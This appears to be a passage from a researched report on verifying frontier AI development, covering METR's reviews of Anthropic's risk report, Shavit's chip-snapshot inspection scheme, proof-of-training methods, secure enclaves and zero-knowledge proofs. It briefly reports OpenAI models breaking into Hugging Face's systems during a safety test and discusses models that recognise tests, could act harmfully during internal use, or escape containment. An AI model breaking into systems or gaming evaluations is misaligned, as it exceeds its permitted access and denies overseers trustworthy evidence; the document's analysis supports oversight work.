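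In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the report. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They were not confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have thought. The review covers a model's conduct as well as its abilities, but its reassuring conclusion depends largely on judgements about ability, so weak elicitation would undermine it.

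That month Anthropic began to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some, such as compute and training information, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see that material and publish their reasoning about it. METR used this access to study how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

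Readers have to take much of this on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. This seems a reasonable way to let an outsider judge the evidence without revealing trade secrets, and a government could do the same. Its weakness is that it depends on developers choosing to take part. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators "have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily.

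### When to look

Before training, a verifier can examine only plans and data. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models "before and during training", where appropriate. Belfield's list is an attempt to make that promise specific. It includes the size of the run, a description of the data, the company's forecast of the model's abilities, its security measures, and the names of the teams that will test the model, with the time they will have. Belfield argues that the paperwork would be a small burden because companies already have all of this information. The more sensitive parts could go only to the home government. Advance notice would let government testers reserve staff. Officials could not tell from the notice alone whether the forecast was right, but they could later compare it with the results.

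During training, developers save intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints, which evaluators can test. Halfway through the 100-day run in the opening example, training has already used 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than three times the EU's threshold, so the model could be dangerous long before the run ends. If the test results are worrying, the developer still has time to tighten security, change the later training or stop. Reassuring results are less informative, because the checkpoint has not yet been through post-training.

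In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a safety test. Shortly afterwards, that same month, some evaluators called for models to be tested earlier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued that release to the public was "just no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing. Chan agreed that earlier tests would help, but doubted that anyone could reliably contain a system much more intelligent than its testers, a problem that earlier testing does not solve.

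After training, a company may use a model internally before releasing it. Anthropic's August report covers a system it calls Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5 and available only inside the company. Internal use is common enough that METR studied it at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). A rule that requires tests only before release would leave such a model untested for as long as the developer kept it in-house, although employees could misuse it and a thief could steal it from the first day.

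The best evidence therefore tends to arrive late. A verifier could ask for a short declaration before the run, then test one or two checkpoints, and do a full evaluation before anyone puts the model to serious use. It would need the training data only if one of those steps raised a question that the developer couldn't answer.

### Weight snapshots without data

In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) suggest limiting what governments collect. They imagine software built into AI chips that checks only whether a developer is plausibly training its model for the stated purpose. It would record a few critical details, "such as snapshots of the AI model weights" or whether the run has passed a compute threshold, but not the training data.

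These two examples differ greatly in how much they expose. A signal that a run has passed a threshold reveals almost nothing about the developer's methods, but it shows only the size of the run. A snapshot of the weights could provide strong evidence of danger because a verifier can run and test the model, but it is also the developer's most valuable asset. Bernabei and colleagues ask whether monitoring would violate personal privacy or proprietary interests, and a snapshot affects the two in opposite ways.

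A snapshot is less intrusive for the people whose writing and personal details are in the training data, because no official reads the text, though language models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data. It is more intrusive for the developer than handing over most kinds of document. The 17.3 trillion tokens in the earlier example would take up roughly 70 terabytes as text, and a thief who got them would still have to pay for the training run. The snapshot is about 350 times smaller and works immediately. A government archive of snapshots from every leading developer would be a very attractive target for foreign intelligence services.

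The snapshot doesn't reveal the stated purpose either. To compare the snapshot with that purpose, the verifier has to test the model or check how the developer produced it. If the aim is testing, the verifier could answer many of the same questions with much less risk by querying the model on the developer's own machines, provided it can be sure it is querying the right model. The case for snapshots is stronger when they are used to prove which model a training run produced. How well the proposal protects privacy then depends on details the article leaves open, mainly who stores the snapshots and whether anyone can open them without the developer's knowledge.

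Bernabei and colleagues expect companies to resist even modest collection of information. They cite Apple's refusal in 2016 to help the FBI open a terrorism suspect's iPhone, a dispute that ended without a ruling because the FBI paid somebody else to break in. But they also note that leading AI companies had already agreed to share safety information voluntarily, and that OpenAI's chief executive had asked the Senate for an international body to verify compute. Reporting on a model's abilities, however, is a much smaller concession than letting a government copy the model.

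### Why uranium is easier

Arms control scholars have studied this conflict between checking and secrecy in other technologies. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that an agreement needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but that inspections can also give a rival information it could use in a war. In simplified form, an agreement can work only if the inspected state can safely allow enough transparency to reveal a violation. For many weapons it cannot, so rival states keep competing even when both would prefer limits.

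Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe extend the argument to technology with civilian and military uses in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They ask how easily an outsider can distinguish the uses, and how closely the technology is integrated into the rest of the economy and the armed forces. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to see more to detect a violation, which raises *a*. If the technology is closely integrated, each inspection also exposes a lot of other information, which lowers *b*. Large-scale AI computing has both problems. The two runs in the opening example look the same from outside, and the data centre that hosts them may also serve banks, hospitals and a defence ministry.

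Uranium is an easier case for inspectors. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent of the isotope uranium-235, while most power reactors use fuel with 3 to 5 per cent and weapons designers want around 90. An inspector can measure the percentage in a small sample without learning how the centrifuges work, so a state can show that its uranium isn't weapons grade while disclosing little else. But most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade is already done when it reaches reactor grade, so a state with a large stock of legal fuel has a head start. A group that downloads a capable general model has a similar head start, because it only has to fine-tune the model.

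A capability evaluation is the closest equivalent to measuring uranium enrichment. It examines the product and needn't reveal how the developer made it, but it is a far worse measure. Enrichment is one number with a fixed physical meaning, and an inspector's presence doesn't change it. The result of an evaluation depends on the choice of tasks, the skill of the testers and possibly whether the model recognises the test. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but they can't detect a stolen model this way because copying it leaves the original in place.

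Governments can make the problem easier by choosing a rule that requires less transparency. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers an agreement under which states would deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks and finding them manageable. Inspectors would have to confirm that the evaluation was genuine and that the developer deployed the same model that was tested, but they wouldn't have to sort every training run into dangerous or harmless.

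## Checking a run from weight snapshots and training records

A developer with a dangerous model could hide it and give inspectors a harmless model of the same size to test. Usage records would not expose the switch. In 2023, Shavit published the first full design for finding out what a developer has actually trained while keeping its data and model confidential. It has six steps:

1. At random moments, each AI chip records a fingerprint of the model weights in its memory.
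2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which contains the run's code and settings, the data in the order the model received them, and copies of the weights saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose some of the developer's chips at random and read the fingerprints from them.
4. For each fingerprint, the developer has to supply a transcript that leads to those weights.
5. A computing cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of the run to check that the transcript is genuine.
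6. The cluster checks the transcript and the resulting model against the rule in force.

A developer could refuse to take part, but Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

In the last step, a government could apply a rule that limits total compute, bans certain content from the training data, caps the share of training that uses reinforcement learning, or sets a maximum score on tests of dangerous capabilities, including tests after further fine-tuning. It could also combine these, as in Shavit's example, where a model that has had more than a set amount of reinforcement learning in writing code must stay below a set score on certain tests.

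### What the chips record

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, any change to the file gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash.

Large models don't fit on one chip, so developers spread the weights over many chips, each holding millions or billions of them. To take a snapshot, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly pauses the chip and copies its weights to the developer's own storage. The firmware keeps only the hash for the inspectors, so the government never builds up an archive of weights, which was the main danger in Bernabei and colleagues' suggestion.

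Snapshots have to come at random times, because a developer that knew the schedule could load other weights just before each one. They also have to be rare. At an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the 20,000 chips in the opening example would produce 2,000 snapshots a day, or one every 43 seconds. If each snapshot held up the whole cluster for a second, the run would lose about 2 per cent of its time.

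Chips would run only firmware that the manufacturer had signed, and manufacturers would sign only versions that take snapshots. Somebody with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat these protections, but Shavit expects most ways of doing so to damage the chip visibly. Inspectors would therefore have to examine chips physically, at the data centre or a neutral site, and check the serial number, the stored hashes and any signs of tampering. Governments would also have to track chips from the factory to their owners, or a developer could train on chips missing from the inspectors' list.

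### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors can catch a developer by finding a single chip with a snapshot from a forbidden run. Shavit calculates how many chips they have to examine:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H / (aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ / T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | To be calculated |
| p | Desired probability of catching the run | 0.9 |
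| H | Size of the training run | 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip can do in a day | 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| C | Chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| T | Length of the run | 30 days |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| e | Base of natural logarithms | About 2.718 |

In this example, the run needs about 3,820 chips for 30 days, which is 3.82 per cent of the developer's stock. At one snapshot every ten days on average, a chip has a 95 per cent chance of taking at least one in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.63 per cent chance of holding evidence of the run. For the chance of missing every such chip to fall to 10 per cent:

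s ≥ log(0.1) / log(0.9637) ≈ 62

That is 62 chips a month, or roughly 760 a year, though Shavit's table gives 771. Either way, inspectors would examine fewer than one chip in a thousand each month.

H is the legal limit, and the guarantee covers runs of at least 2H operations. A snapshot from the first H operations doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can halve H and examine about twice as many chips.

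The formula also assumes that chips work at full speed. In real runs they work more slowly, so the developer needs more of them and is easier to catch. If the developer of the network-attack model in the opening example owned 100,000 chips and trained on 20,000 of them, inspecting 11 at random after a month would give a 90 per cent chance of finding a snapshot. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the developer, because each chip then faces more rounds of inspection. Shavit found that this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent, even for a run that takes 100 times as long.

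Several companies could split a run so that each contributed only a few chips. To catch them, inspectors would have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. Shavit assumes 10 million chips, more than five times the number in 2022, each three times as fast as Nvidia's H100. Inspectors would then need to make 232,000 inspections a year to have a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. If each inspector could examine 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

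A thousand chips a year is about four each working day, which seems plausible if owners send the chips to a central site. The estimate depends more on how much hardware exists. With ten times as much computing power in the world, catching the same run would take ten times as many inspectors, but catching a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would again take only 232 inspectors. The largest runs have probably now passed that size. The system can therefore keep catching the largest runs much more easily than it can keep catching runs that reach a fixed level of danger, because developers can reach that level with less compute each year. The estimate also leaves out the staff and computers needed to check the transcripts.

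### Checking a transcript without reading it

If inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer may produce a transcript to explain it. The transcript could be false, but repeating the whole run to check it would take as much compute as the original run. The developer also won't want officials to read its data and code.

The developer therefore starts by handing over hashes of its settings, data and saved weights, which commit it to one account of the run. Inspectors choose which parts of the run to check and which sample of the data they need. The developer then loads the files into the trusted cluster, which checks that they match the hashes. Starting from one saved copy of the weights, the cluster repeats the training steps that supposedly came next and compares the result with the portion of the weights taken from the chip. It then runs the inspectors' programs to check compliance with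 the rule. Inspectors learn whether the developer passed, but don't see the files.

The inspectors have to trust that the cluster does the calculations it reports, and the developer has to trust that it has no outside connection and keeps nothing afterwards. A third party could run it, or the two sides could supervise it together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call computing infrastructure that rival states both trust "a tall order". Zero-knowledge proofs might one day remove the need for a trusted cluster, but Shavit judged them far too slow for this much computing.

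Shavit also suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do, so that developers can't prepare for them. A developer would then have to let an unknown program read its most valuable files. Limiting the program's output to pass or fail should make this easier to accept, because such a short answer can reveal very little.

### Whether a developer could fake a transcript

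The idea of repeating parts of a run comes from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), by Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, which proposed a way for a developer to prove that it had trained a model itself. The developer saves the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between, and a verifier repeats the training for some of those intervals. The authors hoped that inventing such a record for stolen weights would take at least as much work as training a model honestly.

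That hope was wrong. *SciCheck* (2026) recounts how later researchers constructed false records that passed the check and cost less than honest training. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) says a full remedy depends on a better understanding of optimisation, the process by which training adjusts a model's weights.

Shavit's version of the problem is even harder because the developer already has the true transcript, could use it to help make a false one, and might be willing to spend more on the deception than it spent on the run.

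Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address this harder version, which they call proof-of-training-data. They use a hash of the dataset to set the model's random starting weights and the order of the data. Changing a single character of the data changes both completely, so a developer can't choose a starting point or order that leads to weights it already has.

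Verifiers can also use the fact that a model is briefly better at predicting text it has just been trained on. If the transcript lists a batch of text just before a saved copy of the weights, that copy should predict the batch unusually well. A verifier can check this by running the model on about 1 per cent of the data. These tests take about 1.3 per cent of the original run's compute, not counting any parts of the run that the verifier later repeats.

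Choi and colleagues trained language models with 124 million weights on about 8.8 billion tokens and simulated several kinds of cheating. Their tests detected transcripts that joined two different runs or contained invented weights, and runs that had secretly skipped some of the declared data. They found the same memory effect in published models with up to a billion weights, and it was clearer in the larger ones.

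Undeclared data is a more serious problem for a regulator worried about dangerous models. The memory test can't find it, because the verifier doesn't know what text to try. Repeating the affected part of the run reveals it, but only if the verifier picks the right part. A large addition makes the weights change by an unusual amount, which shows the verifier where to look. Choi and colleagues concede that their checks would miss a modest addition to a few parts of the run.

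If a developer used undeclared data in 1 per cent of the run's parts, a verifier choosing parts at random would have to repeat about 230 of them for a 90 per cent chance of hitting an affected one. In a run of 10,000 parts, that would take 2.3 per cent of the run's compute, which is feasible. But the number of parts to repeat rises quickly as the undeclared share falls, and checking later parts doesn't reveal the earlier violation. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that once an improper step has changed the weights, a developer can carry out every later step correctly, and each will pass.

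The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the model generates its own training data during the run and nobody can fix that data in advance. This gap matters much more now than it did in 2023, because developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

### What researchers have built since

Even an honest developer has trouble repeating part of a run exactly. Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips add in different orders. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) note in *Hawkeye* that these differences can build up over a run and produce different weights. A verifier then has to accept a near match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. Their software reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia GPUs exactly on an ordinary processor, which could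 help a verifier who doesn't have the same chips.

Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed the need for near matches. They wrote software that does every calculation in a fixed order and used it to train a language model with 1.6 billion weights on 400 billion tokens. Anyone can repeat any of its training steps on a single machine, even with a different make of processor, and should get exactly the same numbers. This would expose even a small amount of undeclared data, but only if somebody repeats the step that used it.

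Training this way was about five times slower than with standard software on the same machines. At the 2024 prices mentioned earlier, that slowdown would raise the chip rental for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP from about $70 million to $350 million. Donaghy and colleagues see room for improvement, but few frontier developers would voluntarily pay anything like that much. Their run was also tiny. It took about 3.9 × 10²¹ FLOP by the formula of six operations per weight per token, and each run in the opening example was about 18,000 times larger. They published all their data and code, so they didn't have to keep anything confidential.

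Xia and colleagues' system checks fine-tuning that a client has paid another company to do. They repeated 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion weights and got exactly the same results. They also tried choosing which steps to repeat by looking for signs such as sudden changes in the model's error in the company's own records. When the company had altered a training setting, choosing steps this way rather than at random cut the time needed for a 90 per cent chance of picking an altered step by 49 per cent in one trial and 67 per cent in another. When the company had skipped steps without leaving unusual records, the audit took 38 per cent longer than with random choice.

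Liu and Sharma (2026) report much lower overhead for the developer in *Training Witnesses*. Their software fingerprints the weights at every update and occasionally repeats an update. On a model with 2 billion weights, it added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. A verifier that has the finished model can also check whether the run used a particular piece of text, without seeing the rest of the data. A regulator could use this check to search for known hazardous documents, though it would miss a reworded copy, which would have a different hash. The system relies on a disguised program on the developer's own computer, which Liu and Sharma assume the developer can't alter or imitate. That assumption may be good enough for researchers who want to trust one another's results, but it is a weak basis for an agreement between rival states.

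*OVIG* (2026) offers another way to check outsourced post-training, and allows for small numerical differences between types of hardware. Like Xia and colleagues' system, it starts from a declared dataset, so it doesn't solve the problem of data that a model generates during reinforcement learning.

These projects have made it much more realistic to repeat declared training steps, at least for small models. None has tested Shavit's whole design, from snapshots on the chips to a trusted cluster, on a frontier run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still rates these methods as needing research and development. Baker and colleagues list more than a dozen extra checks that could make false transcripts harder to produce, but say it is unclear which would be enough. One such check is whether a model's performance improves with compute at the usual rate.

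### Chips and jobs that inspectors could miss

Shavit's guarantee covers only the chips that a developer allows inspectors to monitor. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Governments may be unable to upgrade or even find some of them, and a run small enough to fit on those chips could go undetected.

Small runs are also hard to detect on monitored chips. To catch a biology model trained with 10²³ FLOP, the lower threshold in the revoked executive order, inspectors would have to examine about 6,300 of the developer's 100,000 chips each month instead of 62. The design doesn't cover training or fine-tuning on consumer hardware, because Shavit considers the necessary surveillance unacceptable.

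*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor data centres without relying on the chips. A device on the cables would hash everything that enters or leaves. Inspectors could later pick some of the hashes, and the developer would have to supply the original data to a secure facility for checking. With 3,200 random checks, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a developer that had misreported one record in a thousand. The system could work with older chips, but it is still only a design. It would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but it would not directly prevent anyone from training one there.

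AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit knew of no simple way to tell which chips should be taking snapshots. He proposed exempting some chips until a better method appeared. Classifiers such as Rahman and Tajdari's have since made this easier, but theirs did much worse on training that they had deliberately disguised. Baker and colleagues suggest moving other work to ordinary processors, or checking simulations the same way as training, by repeating the calculation between two saved states.

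A verifier could also require the developer to account for all its chip time. In the sampling example, 100,000 chips provide 3 million chip-days a month, and the forbidden run needs about 115,000 chip-days. The developer would have to explain more than 96 per cent of its chip time to rule that run out. This is very difficult when nobody knows exactly how efficiently the chips were working. If the developer's jobs ran at 40 per cent of top speed but the verifier accepted a claim of 30 per cent, a quarter of the chip time attributed to those jobs would be free for something else. Baker and colleagues suggest that verifiers assume efficient use, but an honest developer with inefficient software might then be unable to account for all its chip time.

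### Choosing a rule that tracks danger

If the whole system worked, a regulator would know what had gone into each large run and which model had come out, but would still need a rule to separate the network-attack model from the translator. Shavit leaves that rule to future work, and Baker and colleagues say it remains difficult to find technical rules that achieve a government's aims. Cankaya and colleagues don't address which jobs a government should allow. Xia and colleagues' audit would pass a company that declared a harmful dataset and trained on it as agreed.

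A ban on attack code in the training data would be fairly easy to check, but it could stop a developer from training a model to repair software, and it would miss a model that learned through practice how to attack. Baker and colleagues add that a developer might disguise the subject of its data, for instance by encoding biological sequences so that inspectors don't recognise them.

A limit on test scores tracks danger more closely than a limit on compute. Shavit's design would make such a limit easier to enforce because the snapshots tie the model to the chips that trained it, so a developer would find it much harder to submit a harmless substitute. In the opening example, inspectors could give both models the same hacking test and would probably see a large difference in their scores.

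However, keeping the model secret makes it harder to test well. An inspector who receives only a pass or a fail can't tell whether the model lacked an ability, refused to use it or had the wrong tools. Letting evaluators see the model's answers would help, but would expose some of what the developer wants to protect. A realistic hacking test also takes many long attempts, while Shavit's cluster would have hardware for only small amounts of training and inference.

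With monthly inspections, inspectors might also not discover a forbidden run until a month after it ended, when somebody could already have copied the weights. Shavit proposes looking for runs that have reached only a fraction of the limit. If inspectors set H at a tenth of its value in the example, they would have to examine about 630 chips a month.

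## Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Shavit's inspectors would check training records on a computing cluster that both they and the developer trust, but rival states may never agree on one. Other methods can also reveal one fact about a model to a verifier while keeping the rest secret. A chip can sign a statement about what it ran, a secure enclave can run a test whose workings neither side can see, and a developer can prove a claim about its model mathematically.

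Suppose a government has written 500 multiple-choice questions on dangerous biology. It keeps them secret, because a developer that saw them could train its model to get them wrong. The government and one developer have agreed that any model scoring above 60 per cent needs extra safeguards. The developer has a model with 100 billion weights and will not release the weights or the training data. The government wants to know whether the model scores above 60 per cent, and the developer wants the government to learn nothing else.

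| Tool | What goes in | What comes out | What the government must trust | What the developer must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Measurements of what a chip loaded or did | A signed record | The chip's maker, and that nobody has altered the chip | That the record holds only what it agreed to report |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted weights and an encrypted test | A score, or a pass or fail, with a signed record | The chip's maker and the program in the enclave | The same, and that the program can't leak the weights |
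| Zero-knowledge proof | The weights, which stay with the developer, and the questions | The model's answers, with proofs | The mathematics and its own checking software | That the proofs really hide the weights |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of information that chips could certify. Compute accounting measures how much work a chip has done, and workload classification identifies the type of work. Detailed workload verification covers properties of the model or its data, such as whether a dataset contains material on building weapons or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. The biology score requires detailed verification. Heim and colleagues thought in 2024 that compute providers could not yet do this without looking at a customer's code or data.

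### A signed statement from the chip

Attestation uses a pair of linked keys. Only the holder of the private key can produce a signature, but anyone can check it with the public key.

1. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key that should never leave it, and the verifier receives the matching public key.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer signed its firmware and calculates a hash of the software it has loaded.
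3. The chip signs the hash with its private key, along with any other measurements, such as the number of operations it has performed.
4. The verifier checks the signature, which shows that the record came from that chip and that nobody has changed it since.

Nvidia's H100 can already do much of this, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. It also has counters for its operations, memory use and power. But Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and a chip's owner can access them through the firmware, so their readings are weak evidence if the owner wants to cheat.

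In the example, attestation could show that a chip had loaded a particular model and test program. It would not hide the test questions from the developer, who runs the machine. It also covers only the chips that report, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that a developer could leave some out. They also warn that in a large run only some of the chips handle the training data directly. A verifier would need records from the whole cluster to establish what data went into the model.

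Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more ambitious design, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes it as a second processor that would sit beside each AI chip in a sealed enclosure and monitor every instruction and all the data going in and out. It could certify how much compute a run used and record hashes of the training data. It could also support claims that a chip was not used for something, by showing that the declared jobs account for all of the chip's work.

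Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to be less secure and to check only simpler rules. Researchers have not worked out how much the second processor would slow a chip down, and there are no working prototypes of on-chip metering, so nobody has measured the overhead for a model of any size. The taxonomy cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. Even if work started now, enough chips would not be in use for five and a half to eight years.

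### A test inside a secure enclave

The biology test needs far less new hardware. An enclave is the isolated hardware that cloud companies already offer for confidential computing, and the model and the questions can meet there without either side seeing the other's file. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version. Applied to the example, it would go like this:

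1. The enclave starts from a published program that both sides can inspect. It creates a new pair of keys, and the chip signs a statement linking the public key to that program.
2. Each side checks the statement and encrypts its own file so that only this enclave can open it. The developer sends the weights. The government sends its questions and a program to mark the answers.
3. The enclave decrypts the files, puts the questions to the model and calculates a single overall result.
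4. The chip signs a statement linking the result to hashes of the model and the test, and the enclave sends the statement to a public log.

The developer might worry that the government's marking program would copy the weights, so the enclave runs that program in isolation and releases only the overall result. Later, the developer can serve the model from another enclave, which checks that the model's hash matches the one in the log. Users, or the government, then know that the model being served is the one that was tested.

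Both sides have to trust the company that makes the enclave, which in this trial was Amazon. If they trust different companies, they can run the test on both kinds of hardware, and each side can rely on the result from the hardware it trusts. But this doubles the number of places from which the weights or the questions could leak.

Schnabl and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on an ordinary GPU, a ratio of about 48. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 compares the GPU with an ordinary processor without the enclave. Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor instead of a GPU, and the enclave roughly doubled the cost of using that processor. If each of the government's 500 questions took 1,000 tokens, the test would take about 75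 hours and cost $29 in the enclave, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. Any government could afford the enclave's cost for a model of this size.

Accuracy is a bigger worry. To fit the model into the enclave's memory, the researchers compressed its weights to four bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4 per cent on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed one on the GPU scored 58.9 per cent. If the limit had been 55 per cent, the developer could have passed with the compressed model and then released the uncompressed one. The two sides would have to test the version that people will use.

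GPUs with enclaves would avoid most of this compression, and Schnabl and colleagues expect them to reduce the overhead to about fivefold. When they wrote, an enclave could not span several GPUs, so the 200-gigabyte model in the example would not have fitted on an H100, which has 80 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia had indicated that its next generation would support larger groups of GPUs.

A 2026 pilot came closer to the example because it used a real commercial model and real confidential questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as a way to build trust in tests of proprietary models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the auditing organisation AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry group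 that develops benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then did the same with its own prompts. However, Flash-Lite is one of Google's smaller models, and the company took part by choice.

Developers also have their own reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic has studied it as a way to keep users' data private and to protect the weights of its Claude models from theft. If a government asks for an enclave test, the test may therefore require equipment that the developer already wants.

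### A proof that needs no trusted chip

With a zero-knowledge proof, neither side has to trust a chip maker. The developer publishes a commitment to its weights, which fixes them without revealing them. It then runs the model on a question and produces a proof that the model's answer came from the committed weights. The government's software can check the proof without having the weights.

A simple case shows why checking can take much less work than computing. Suppose a developer says that multiplying two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns, gives a third table C. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes 10¹² steps. A verifier can instead choose a random column of numbers, r, and check whether

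A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes about 3 × 10⁸ steps, and if C is wrong the two sides will almost certainly differ. The verifier in this example still sees all three tables. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate random checks, and the zero-knowledge ones also disguise the numbers.

The largest model in any of these trials is Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights but uses only 16 billion of them for each token. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) announced the system, FlashProve, and suggested that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, reports that FlashProve handles about 111 tokens a second on one H100. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, reports that proving takes 71 to 93 times as much time per GPU as a fast commercial set-up needs to process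 the same text.

That would be far too slow for a chatbot with millions of users but tolerable for an occasional test. By default, each FlashProve proof covers a single token following up to 1,024 tokens of text, which suits a multiple-choice question. If every question used all 1,024 tokens, one H100 could prove all 500 answers in about 77 minutes. If a test asked the model to plan a long laboratory project, its output would be much harder to prove.

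Unlike a secure enclave, which protects both sides' secrets, a cryptographic proof reveals the government's questions to the developer, because the developer has to run the model itself. If the developer has already committed to its weights, it can't retrain that model to fail the questions, but it could train its next model to fail them. The government would therefore need new questions for each test, and good questions about dangerous biology are hard to write.

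The model in the proof also differs slightly from the one in use, because FlashProve first converts the model to exact whole-number arithmetic. Solberg reports that the converted model's preferred next token differed from the original's 6.8 per cent of the time on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. Test scores may change less. Solberg's own system, Sable, makes a similar conversion, and two models it converted scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on a general-knowledge test. A model that scores 59 per cent against a limit of 60 would still need a closer look.

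Sable can prove that a whole reply came from a particular model. Proving 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion weights took 92.5 seconds, and proving generally takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. But the proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg recommends Sable for models whose weights are already public.

Song wants to avoid the conversion by proving random samples of the calculations that the provider's normal software performs. His system is meant to catch companies that secretly substitute a cheaper model. Its default settings would let a provider skip almost half of the computation, or replace almost half of the words in a reply, and still pass. A developer with a dangerous model could use that freedom to spoil its answers. Song can reduce the tolerance to a tenth, but proving then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

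### Proving how a developer trained a model

Proofs about training are much further off. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates proving times for models with up to 13 billion weights by adding up timings of separate operations, without proving a full training run. Baker and colleagues estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. A run that costs $70 million at the 2024 rental prices used earlier would then cost about $35 trillion.

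In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think a different design could avoid most of this overhead. The developer would commit to its data, starting weights and architecture before training, and publish hashes of intermediate results during the run. An auditor's device would hash the messages passing between machines, so that the developer couldn't invent a run afterwards. The developer would have to prove only the steps that the auditor picked at random.

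They estimate that this would add 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of training a model with 405 billion weights, not counting the proofs themselves. Most of the increase comes from making the training exactly repeatable, which slowed the training of a model with 7 billion weights by 1.6 to 8.2 per cent on eight GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues found a much larger, fivefold slowdown, probably because their software also had to give identical results on different makes of chip.

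The rest is still a plan, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems and expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training spread over several data centres, and most leading developers now use at least one of these. Its first use might be to confirm that a conventional pre-training run stayed below a compute threshold.

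### If the owner tampers with the hardware

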